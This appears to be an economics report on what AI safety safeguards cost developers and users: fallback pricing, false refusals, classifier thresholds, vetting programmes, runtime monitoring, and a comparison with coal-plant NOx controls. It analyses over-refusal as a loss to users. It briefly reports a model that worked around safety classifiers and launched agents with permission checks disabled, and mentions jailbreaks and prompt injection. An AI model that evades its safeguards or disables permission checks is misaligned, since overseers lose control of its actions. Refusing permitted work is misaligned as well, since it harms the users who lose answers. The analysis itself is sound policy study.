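Switching to a fallback model could make a long conversation much more expensive. Providers store text that a model has already processed, and charge a tenth of the base input price when the same model reads it again. A new model has to process the whole conversation from the start, and storing the text for it normally costs 1.25 or 2 times the base input price, depending on how long the provider keeps it. Suppose a conversation contains 100,000 stored tokens and the fallback model's base price is $5 per million tokens. At the lower storage rate, the switch would cost about 63 cents,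 compared with 5 cents if the conversation had already been stored for the fallback model.

Anthropic gives customers a fallback credit to cover this difference, so that they don't pay to store the same conversation twice. The credit is automatic when Anthropic's systems handle the fallback, but developers who write their own retry have to claim it. For Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* sets a five-minute limit and requires the conversation to match the blocked request exactly, apart from any partial answer added at the end. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no fallback credit, so a customer who retries one of its blocked requests on another model pays the full cost of storing the conversation again.

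## What users bear in refusals, weaker answers and delay

Some of the burdens of a safety check are not financial. For example, a student whose harmless question triggers a classifier may get no answer, or may wait longer for one from a weaker model.

These losses can easily exceed the cost of running the check. Suppose, as before, that a query costs $0.002 to answer, so a check with a 1% overhead costs $0.00002. If the check wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless queries and an average answer is worth 4 cents to the user, the refusals cost as much as running the check. For a programmer paid $100 an hour, an answer that saves one minute is worth $1.67, and the refusals then cost about 40 times as much as the check. The loss is smaller if the programmer can rephrase the question or gets a good answer from a fallback model.

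### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system blocks it. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the classifier can see. Let $H$ be the expected damage from answering a harmful request and $V$ the value lost by blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better on average when

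$$pH > (1 - p)V, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{p}{1 - p} > \frac{V}{H}$$

If a blocked answer was worth one dollar and a harmful answer would do a million dollars of damage, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Among requests right at that threshold, about a million are harmless for each harmful one. A developer worried about biological weapons may therefore block a great many harmless questions even with a good classifier.

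Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Claude Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless.

Blocking more requests does not always add much protection. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Every model Anthropic then tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had an interest in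 playing down the flaw, but if its tests were right, programmers lost answers because of a classifier that denies attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

A better classifier can wrongly refuse fewer requests and also miss fewer attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early version that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website and an improved version that refused about 1.74%. Fewer of a sample of earlier attacks got past the improved version, though those attacks were not designed to defeat it. The researchers also found that, for the same level of protection, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions. A developer can therefore spare its users some refusals by spending more on computing.

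### From 3,800 refusals per million to 500

The classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 study raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and its 2026 system flagged 0.05% of queries. Per million harmless queries, that would be 3,800 refusals with the 2025 classifiers and 500 with the 2026 system. Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop, but it measured the two rates differently.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
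|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Refusals added to the model's own | All queries the system would have refused |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations on Claude's website | A month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

The 2025 rate comes from about 19 extra refusals, so chance alone could put it anywhere between roughly 0.2% and 0.55%. It is counted per conversation, and a conversation can contain many queries, so it makes the 2025 system look worse than a rate per query would. But that system also had fewer subjects to block, whereas the version that refused 1.74% had rules covering all four kinds of weapon. The 2026 figure includes real attacks and requests that the model would have declined anyway, so the number of harmless queries newly refused is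 probably below 500 per million.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues provide a closer comparison. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic, and the newer design refused 0.05%, about a third less. Their two-stage cascade without a probe refused even less, 0.036%. Adding the probe cut computing about eightfold but raised refusals to 0.05%, or 140 more per million queries. At $0.002 a query, the computing saved is worth about $116 per million queries. If all 140 extra refusals were mistakes and each cost users more than 83 cents, users lost more than Anthropic saved. Some of the 140 may have been real attacks, however.

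### Who gets refused

Average rates understate how often people with harmless chemistry questions are blocked. The 2025 classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless chemistry queries from real users, nine times their average on ordinary traffic. They blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did.

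At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, somebody who sends 50 queries a day gets a false refusal about once every 40 days. A chemist who sent as many queries, and whose work resembled the GPQA questions, would have got about 13 false refusals a day from the 2025 classifiers.

### Claude Fable 5 and biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's announcement, but the system sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that these included basic questions about cancer. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's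 Benchmark Problems* (2026) in the newsletter The Batch.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. It no longer trusted that approach because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Useful and dangerous biology can also look alike; for example, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology queries at launch, although it knew most were harmless, so that people in other fields could use the model without waiting for a more precise classifier.

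Biologists lost little compared with a delayed launch, because they would have been using Opus 4.8 either way. But they could not use the new model for most of their work, as they could have if it had launched under the old, narrow safeguards.

The revised classifier Anthropic released in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework should have seen far fewer fallbacks, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

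The 85% reduction is in the number of fallbacks, and it may not benefit all users equally. Patients and students probably ask many more biology questions than virologists do, so unblocking their questions could account for almost all of the reduction even if virologists noticed no change.

Security researchers and programmers had similar complaints. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. Losing customers gives a developer a financial reason to reduce false refusals, but a few thousand virologists may bring in too little revenue to have much influence, even if the classifier often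 blocks them.

### What a weaker answer costs

A fallback model can recover most of the correct answers lost to refusals, at least on exam questions. Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get the refusals unless they set up a fallback themselves. Across all of Vals AI's tests, counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a company choosing a model by its overall score would hardly notice the refusals.

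Harder work seems to suffer more. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Biologists doing original research, who are among the people most likely to trigger a fallback, may therefore also lose the most from it.

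One false alarm can weaken many answers. After a fallback in Claude's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Switching back may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. A false alarm early in a long session can therefore weaken many more answers than one near the end, though both add the same amount to the share of sessions affected.

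Users lose more when they don't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer, because they may not look for a better one elsewhere. Claude's apps notify users when the model changes, but at launch Fable 5 also had hidden safeguards on work to develop advanced AI models. After criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

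### Waiting

Safety checks can also make users wait, though a cascade can keep the average delay small. If a second check delays an answer by half a second and runs on 5.5% of traffic, the average delay is under 0.03 seconds. But a toxicologist whose every question looks suspicious waits the full half-second each time.

Falling back to a second model adds delay because that model starts only after the first attempt has failed. Users can turn off automatic switching, but then a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model. Short delays can also add up for agents. A one-second check before each of 500 commands adds more than eight minutes to a task.

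### Trusted access

A developer can spare some specialists these losses by checking who they are, rather than relying as much on the text to guess their intentions. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program applies safeguards that permit more biology work to approved professionals. Security workers whose defensive work triggers blocks can apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program for Opus models. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies.

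Vetting replaces losses on many queries with a fixed cost per person. Suppose an application takes ten hours of a virologist's time, at $100 an hour, and the developer spends $500 reviewing it. If false refusals cost the virologist $10 every working day, vetting recovers the combined $1,500 after 150 working days. A teacher who loses $10 a year would never recover the cost. The scheme therefore suits full-time specialists, while occasional users keep getting refusals. Some specialists may miss out too, because the life sciences programme is by invitation only, according to the software company IntuitionLabs.

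The developer initially pays for the review and may recover the cost through its prices, while applicants have to do the paperwork and wait. People outside the scheme bear the risk that a vetted user turns out to be dangerous. That risk is real. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reported that Anthropic has stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. A job at a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, so a developer still has to pay for some monitoring of the people it has approved.

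Users can also lose access to a model when its developer can't vet them. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

Some users also give up confidentiality. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false refusals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret test questions.

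### Refusals that come from training

Training fixes also cause false refusals. On the 1,000 chemistry queries that Anthropic used in 2025, the model refused 3.6% because of its own training, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The break-even formula should therefore include trained refusals in $q$, the value a training fix loses per query. If a developer removed these classifiers and instead trained the model to refuse 7% of chemistry queries, it would save computing, but chemists would be no better off.

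Filtering dangerous text out of the training data may produce fewer refusals, but a virologist may get a weaker answer with no warning, because no classifier has blocked anything. Filtering also makes it harder to make an exception for a trusted user. Anthropic could give cyberdefenders Mythos 5 by lifting some of Fable 5's safeguards, but lifting safeguards would not restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out.

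## What developers have adopted, and whether cost explains it

A false refusal or a slow answer hurts the user first, and it reduces the developer's profit only if the user leaves or pays less. Most of the harm that a safety measure prevents would also have fallen on people other than the developer. A developer deciding whether to add one therefore has a financial reason to count only some of its benefits and drawbacks.

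### When a measure pays for the developer

Suppose that a check costs $c$ per query and that the developer recovers a share $\rho$ of this by raising its price. After adding the check, it still sells $Q$ queries. It loses $L$ others because of the higher price or because of refusals, and each of those used to earn a profit of $m$. If the check spares the developer $B$ in lawsuits, lost reputation and other harm to itself, the developer gains when

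$$(1-\rho)\,cQ + mL < B$$

Any fixed cost of building the check also belongs on the left. Harm to anyone else doesn't appear at all.

In the earlier market with three identical developers, a check with a 20% overhead costs 40 cents per million tokens. A developer that adds it alone can raise its price by only 10 cents. It bears the other 30 cents on the 1.7 trillion tokens it still sells, or $0.51 million. It also loses sales of 0.3 trillion tokens, which used to earn $2 per million, or $0.60 million. If the check prevents $3 million of harm, of which $0.6 million would have fallen on the developer, then adding it costs the developer $1.11 million and saves it only $0.6 million, so the developer leaves it out.

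Society would have gained about $2.1 million. Running the check costs $0.68 million in computing, and the slight fall in total sales costs customers and developers another $0.2 million. Two thirds of the sales that the careful developer loses move to its rivals, which is a loss to that developer but not to society.

With a 1% overhead, the check would cost the developer only about $0.06 million, and the developer would add it. A check with a 20% overhead could also be worthwhile if all three developers ran it. Each would lose $0.39 million of profit but come out ahead if the check spared each of them $0.6 million. As before, though, each would have a reason to drop the check.

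The example assumes that the harm disappears. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack has a strong reason to switch to a developer that doesn't check, and the more attackers switch, the less society gains from one developer's checks.

### What the leading developers run

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table lists the companies' overall grades alongside measures that the institute or the companies have described, including some from after that date.

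| Developer | Grade | Safety measures and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model; fallback to a weaker model |
| OpenAI | C | Topic classifiers followed by a reasoning model; classifiers that read activations; monitoring for misbehaviour by the model |
| Google DeepMind | C | Probes that look for cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini |
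| Meta | D+ | Published safety framework; rewards for finding flaws, including those linked to catastrophic risks |
| Z.ai | D- | Some safety research built into products; no published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Safety work by both the Qwen model team and a company security team; no published framework |
| xAI | F | Risk thresholds, but no procedure linking them to decisions about release |
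| DeepSeek | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | No published framework |

OpenAI added to its checks with several releases in 2026. For GPT-5.4 in March, a fast classifier picked out text about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then determined whether the user could see the answer (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). In July, it added classifiers that read a model's activations, as probes do. If their readings indicate that a harmful answer is likely, the system stops showing text to the user while a separate check determines whether to continue (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

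In September, OpenAI began monitoring GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour by the model itself whenever customers use it with tools. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that this may interrupt legitimate work. When the monitor intervenes, people using ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may be able to review the action, but a task run through OpenAI's API just stops.

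OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor how their models are used internally. Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, its Mythos 5.1 model worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with permission checks turned off. No customer pays for this internal use, so the developer can't add the cost of monitoring it to a customer's bill.

The grades are only a rough guide to which companies use runtime checks, because they also cover topics such as whistleblowing and military contracts. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the institute's survey. A company that publishes no framework may also still filter its own chatbot.

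Documentation is also patchy for AI agents, where the company selling the product often did not make the model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no documented guardrails for nine agents. Only seven had documented defences against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Of the index's 240 entries about safety and evaluation, 135 were blank.

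Consumer agents usually came with some protection built in. Platforms where businesses build their own agents, including Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offered guardrails as optional modules. OpenAI runs extensive checks on its models but leaves some further protection to the companies that build on them. This fits the adoption condition if customers are likely to blame the business whose agent caused the damage rather than the platform.

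Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents, and the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. Some of the nine may therefore have undocumented guardrails. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so checks by the model's developer may protect them anyway.

### Evidence that cost mattered

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the overhead and refusal rate of the company's first classifier system "limited the deployment viability" of it. They mention the two together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. They were also introducing a cheaper replacement, which gave them a reason to stress the old system's drawbacks. But they work for the company that had to pay for the old system, so their remark is better evidence that cost affects adoption than a general argument about competitive markets.

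Cost also affected which runtime check Google DeepMind developed for Gemini, but not its view that Gemini needed one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* considers probes because running a second language model on every request is expensive. Google DeepMind had already rejected relying on training the model to refuse, which had the lowest running cost, because current training methods were not robust enough.

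Google deployed probes even though its researchers found that their techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. A measure this limited might not have been worth using if it had doubled the cost of the service. But the probes cost almost nothing to run, so even a small reduction in harm to Google would justify using them.

Cost also limits how much content OpenAI's safety reasoning model checks. OpenAI says only that the flexibility of this approach "sometimes" more than justifies the extra expense.

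OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, but gave the new activation classifiers only to Sol and Terra. Luna, the cheapest, kept the older topic classifiers and the reasoning model. This seems at first to be stronger evidence that cost affects adoption, since a company worried about margins might well leave a check off its cheapest product.

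Classifiers of this kind usually cost very little per query, so running costs are an unlikely reason to leave them out. The fixed cost is a more plausible reason, because OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each model. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to what each model can do. Luna could be less dangerous than Sol even though both are above the same threshold.

All this evidence comes from measures that companies adopted or improved. If a team rejected a check because it was too expensive, the check would probably not appear in a public document, so the published record may understate the effect of cost.

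### Risk thresholds and expensive checks

Developers have also adopted checks that use a lot of computing before less demanding ones were ready. By October 2025, OpenAI was using up to 16% of its computing for safety reasoning in some launches, nine months before it introduced activation classifiers. The monitoring it added for GPT-6 Astra came "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

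These decisions followed the models' capabilities more closely than the price of checking them. OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards above set thresholds of dangerous capability, including High and the more serious Critical. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the protections.

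Anthropic's releases show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests, but the far more capable Fable 5 had broad ones. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, an earlier model of Fable 5's class, only to selected organisations. It waited until June to offer the public a model of that class, with new safeguards.

A threshold can make an expensive check profitable. If the developer will not release a model without the check, then $B$ in the adoption condition includes all the extra profit from the new model. Figures from Anthropic's prospectus suggested that serving customers costs at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. Suppose a developer with that cost can keep selling its old model without a check, or move all its customers to a new model that needs one. If it can't pass on any of the overhead $o$, the new model has to raise revenue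 by more than

$$\frac{0.82}{0.82 - 0.18\,o} - 1$$

To cover the overhead, a new model would have to raise revenue by 0.2% if the overhead is 1%, by 5.5% if it is 23.7%, and by 28% if a monitor doubles the cost of answering ($o = 1$). A major new model could easily bring in 5.5% more revenue, so a developer would often pay for the old classifiers if it couldn't release the model without them. The calculation leaves out the cost of developing the new model, which the developer has already paid, and any customers lost to refusals.

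Cost could affect a company's decision about whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, but later concluded that it had not reached that level. It used the same reasoning to rate the smaller GPT-5.4 mini below High. The main evidence was a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed a set of tasks modelling the main workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

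The trial also produced an estimate across tasks, in which success with AI was about 1.4 times success without it. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable, but a company that must pay for the safeguards above a threshold has a financial interest in reading uncertain evidence this way.

OpenAI still gave GPT-5.4 mini its full safety training, including on biology. The difference in running costs could explain this, but a cautious company would do the same even if cost were not a factor.

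### Governments, reputation and technical readiness

Government pressure can quickly change a developer's decision. After US export controls took Fable 5 off sale in June 2026, Anthropic worked with the government on a stricter classifier, although weaker models had matched the reported result in Anthropic's own tests. Resuming sales was probably worth far more to the company than the classifier cost to run.

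Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). By restricting the release, OpenAI temporarily gave up sales but did not add to the cost of each query. Legal liability can also make it more expensive to leave a check out.

The effect of reputation is harder to assess. The Future of Life Institute (2026) publishes its Index partly to put reputational pressure on companies, but of the eight companies it had graded before, four received a lower grade this time and only Meta improved. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development.

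A pause can cost a company far more than a filter, so concern for its reputation might persuade it to pay for a filter but not a pause. In the same year, Anthropic and OpenAI retreated from promises to pause and expanded their runtime checks. Cost could explain both decisions, but so could a belief that the checks had made a pause less necessary.

Concern for reputation can also discourage developers from using a check, because users notice false refusals immediately, while the people a check protects usually never find out. Complaints may have contributed to Anthropic's effort to reduce biology fallbacks, along with its stated aim of making the model more useful.

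Sometimes the main obstacle is that no good enough safeguard exists yet. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's protections. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

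The UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it learned about, but reports that the institute expected to find more. A developer in this position can't simply buy a reliable check, so it has to choose between delaying the release, restricting who can use the model and accepting some risk.

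The evidence suggests that risk thresholds and government pressure have done more than running costs to determine whether the leading developers add a major check. Cost seems to have more influence on which type of check they choose and how much traffic it covers. Smaller companies have less to lose from a scandal and get less government attention, so cost may well determine whether they add a check at all.

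### Open-weight models

A company can put filters on its own chatbot, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Alibaba's security team, for example, can check traffic on Alibaba's servers, but not to a copy of a Qwen model on someone else's computer. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to add checks, and pays for any they add.

Training fixes are the only safety measures that come with a model's weights. Whoever receives the weights can undo these fixes with further training, though pretraining data filters like O'Brien's resist this much better than most other fixes.

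A developer can publish a separate guard model for others to use, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. Anyone can use and modify it without a licence fee, which removes most of the fixed cost of building a check, but they still have to pay to run it. At Amazon's prices, checking one message against a 1,000-token policy with the smaller version costs about four times as much as a short answer from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google.

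Operators of the same model can have very different reasons to adopt a guard. A bank that runs a customer service chatbot has good reason to pay for one because it could face lawsuits and bad publicity. An anonymous website has less to lose. Somebody who downloads a model to write malicious software gains nothing from a guard and will leave it out however cheap it is. Guard models can therefore help protect a service from its users, but they can't protect the public from an operator who chooses not to use them.

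Open-weight models also reduce the benefit of runtime checks on other models. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's work in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models. If an attacker can get the same help from a downloaded model, blocking the request on Fable 5 prevents little harm. This argument is weaker for abilities that only the most advanced closed models have.

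Public documents include some examples of companies that use or test guard models, but these don't show how common the practice is. HubSpot, which sells business software, protects its Breeze agents with Purple Llama, a set of open safety tools from Meta, although the agents run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI lists the chat platform Discord and the safety company SafetyKit among the early testers of its guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI lets developers decide "how, if at all," to use the model's conclusions.

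A better measure of adoption than downloads would be the share of queries to open-weight models that pass through a guard model before the user sees the answer. One downloaded copy of a guard model might check millions of messages a day, while a thousand others sit unused. Companies that host open-weight models for others could calculate this share for their own traffic, but not for models that people run privately.

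### How to test the role of cost

Amazon could test the effect of price with its own records, because it cut the price of its content filter in December 2024 while its word filter remained free. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the shares of customers using the content filter before and after the cut, and $W_0$ and $W_1$ the shares using the free word filter. An estimate of the effect of the price cut is

$$(A_1 - A_0) - (W_1 - W_0)$$

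Suppose use of the content filter rose from 20% to 35%, and use of the free word filter from 30% to 36%. The estimated effect of the price cut would be 15 minus 6, or 9 percentage points. Subtracting the word filter's growth removes influences that affected both filters, such as new laws or greater public concern about AI. The method assumes that use of both would have grown equally without the price cut. Amazon could check this assumption by comparing their growth in earlier months.

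Anthropic has similar records for auto mode, which it made free on several plans a week before making it the default. A jump in use during that week would suggest that the price had discouraged use, although the announcement may also have attracted users.

Neither test would show much about how a leading developer chooses its own safeguards. Researchers would need cases in which a check became cheaper while the model's risk rating and the law stayed the same. After the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1%, the company began blocking a much wider range of biology questions, but its models had also become better at biology by then, so the lower overhead may not be the reason. A clearer case would be Anthropic extending the cheaper classifiers to an older model whose risk rating had not changed.

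Developers could also disclose the checks they considered and rejected, with each check's estimated overhead, its false refusal rate and the reason for rejecting it. If they often rejected effective checks with high overhead but adopted equally effective ones with low overhead for models of similar risk, cost would be the likely explanation. If most of the rejected checks failed in testing, technical readiness would explain more.

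## What pollution control shows about running costs

AI developers have not published the records that these tests need, but the American power industry has produced similar ones for years. Coal plants report their emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the data. Researchers have used the data to study which pollution controls plants bought and whether the plants kept running them.

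Burning coal produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which react in sunlight to form ozone, a gas that harms lungs and crops. A plant owner can choose a NOx control that is expensive to install, or one that is cheap to install but costs more to run each year. AI developers face a similar choice between training fixes and runtime measures.

### Paying to install and paying to run

The most effective control is selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cleans the exhaust. The plant injects ammonia or urea into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, where the ammonia turns the NOx into nitrogen and water. SCR can remove up to 90% of the NOx, but the owner has to keep buying ammonia and replacing worn catalyst. Selective non-catalytic reduction uses similar chemicals without the catalyst. Low-NOx burners and other changes to combustion reduce the NOx formed as the coal burns.

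*Emissions Trading, Electricity Industry Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie, 2005) estimates the costs below for coal plants in competitive electricity markets. The running costs include permits for the NOx a plant still emitted, at about $4,500 a ton.

| Control | Installation cost per kilowatt of capacity | Running cost per kilowatt-hour | Reduction in NOx |
|---|---|---|---|
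| SCR | $70.55 | 0.51 cents | Up to 90% |
| Low-NOx burners | $25.01 | 0.72 cents | 15–50% |
| Selective non-catalytic reduction | $16.16 | 0.97 cents | Up to 35% |
| Other combustion changes | $12.71 | 0.94 cents | 15–50% |

Suppose a 500-megawatt plant needs permits only from May to September and runs at 64% of capacity in those months, the average for these plants. SCR would cost it $29 million more to install than other combustion changes and save it about $5 million each summer. Ignoring interest, the owner would recover the extra cost in just under six summers. A plant that ran half as much would need more than eleven, so SCR, like a training fix, pays off only with enough use.

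A simulation in *Restructuring and the Cost of Reducing NOx Emissions in Electricity Generation* (Palmer, Burtraw and colleagues, 2001) shows the same effect for a whole region. Extending a summer limit on NOx to the full year led more plants to choose SCR and cut the average cost of removal from $2,112 to $1,133 per ton. Total compliance spending rose only about 27%, probably because plants could use the same equipment for more of the year.

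Like an AI output filter, SCR treats what the main process has already produced. But much of its cost comes upfront, as with a training fix, and the owner can avoid the rest by turning it off. Purchases of SCR therefore show how owners weigh upfront payments against later ones. Its use afterwards shows whether they keep paying to run a safeguard they already own.

### Which controls owners bought

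Fowlie studied how coal plants in 19 eastern states prepared for a NOx trading programme that took effect in 2003 and 2004. Each plant needed a tradable permit, called an allowance, for every ton of NOx it emitted in summer. Twelve of the states had restructured their electricity industries, so plants there sold power in a competitive wholesale market. In the other seven, a state commission still set prices to cover utilities' approved costs.

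The data included 702 generating units, and the 2005 estimates used 588 of them. With software from the power industry's own research institute, Fowlie worked out what each available control would have cost each unit. A logit model then estimated how those costs affected the owner's choice. In simplified form, the probability that an owner chooses control $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\alpha_i + \beta_V V_i + \beta_K K_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j + \beta_V V_j + \beta_K K_j}}$$

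Here $K_i$ is the cost of installing the control, $V_i$ is its running cost per summer, and $\alpha_i$ reflects how owners feel about the technology apart from its cost. The weights $\beta_K$ and $\beta_V$ are negative if higher costs make owners less likely to choose a control. Fowlie let these weights differ between competitive and regulated markets to see whether owners facing the same costs chose differently.

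Fowlie (2010), in *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement*, concludes that plants in competitive markets were less likely to adopt capital-intensive pollution controls than regulated or publicly owned plants. In the 2005 version of the paper, a 1% rise in the installation cost of one such control, selective catalytic reduction (SCR), reduced the probability of choosing it by about 11% in competitive markets and 6% in regulated ones. A simpler version of the model put the falls at 1.5% and 0.7%. Both models show a larger fall in competitive markets, but their estimates differ so much that the size of the effect is uncertain.

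Differences between the plants don't seem to explain the result. Units in the two groups had nearly the same average size and age, and SCR would have cost slightly less to install in the competitive markets, where fewer owners chose it.

The 2005 estimates also suggest that owners in general disliked paying upfront. In the simplest model, $\beta_V$ is −0.30 and $\beta_K$ is −0.08, so an owner would spend up to $3.75 on installation to save $1 every summer. (The paper's text reverses this trade-off.) For equipment that lasts decades, that amounts to demanding a return of about 27% a year. In the 500-megawatt example, SCR costs an extra $5.70 to install for each dollar it saves per summer, so an owner who cared only about these costs would reject it.

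### Who paid for the equipment

State commissions usually let regulated utilities raise electricity prices to pay for NOx controls, and trade press reports suggested that utilities could also earn a return on the equipment. Kentucky's law assured utilities that they would recover both installation and running costs. Plant owners in competitive markets had no such assurance and could recover these costs only if wholesale prices were high enough.

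Owners in competitive markets also found it harder to borrow. Fowlie notes that credit downgrades in the energy sector outnumbered upgrades by 182 to 15 in 2002, and that the downgrades mostly hit companies selling into competitive markets. A major retrofit could cost more than $50 million per unit. At least one independent power company cancelled an SCR project to protect its cash flow.

The equipment cost about the same in both kinds of market, but the risk of not recovering that cost fell on customers in one and on owners in the other. This is evidence that who bears a cost can change which safeguard a company adopts. Nobody has measured this effect for AI.

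Regulated utilities did not necessarily make the better choice. Economists have long argued that a firm will buy too much equipment if its regulator allows it a return above its cost of borrowing, though evidence from the power industry is mixed. Some customers may have paid for SCR where a cheaper control would have been enough. Using plant-level data, Grinstein and Larkin (2021) found that competitive pressure to cut costs after restructuring could be good for the environment.

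Competition did not necessarily spare customers either. In the simulation by Palmer and colleagues, NOx limits cost consumers money and barely affected producers when every state had a competitive market, but producers bore the loss when only some states did. These results fit with Fowlie's if the industry as a whole can pass on its costs but each owner is unsure of recovering its own. The wholesale price also depends on what other plants spend, so an owner that spends $50 million when its rivals don't may not recover the money.

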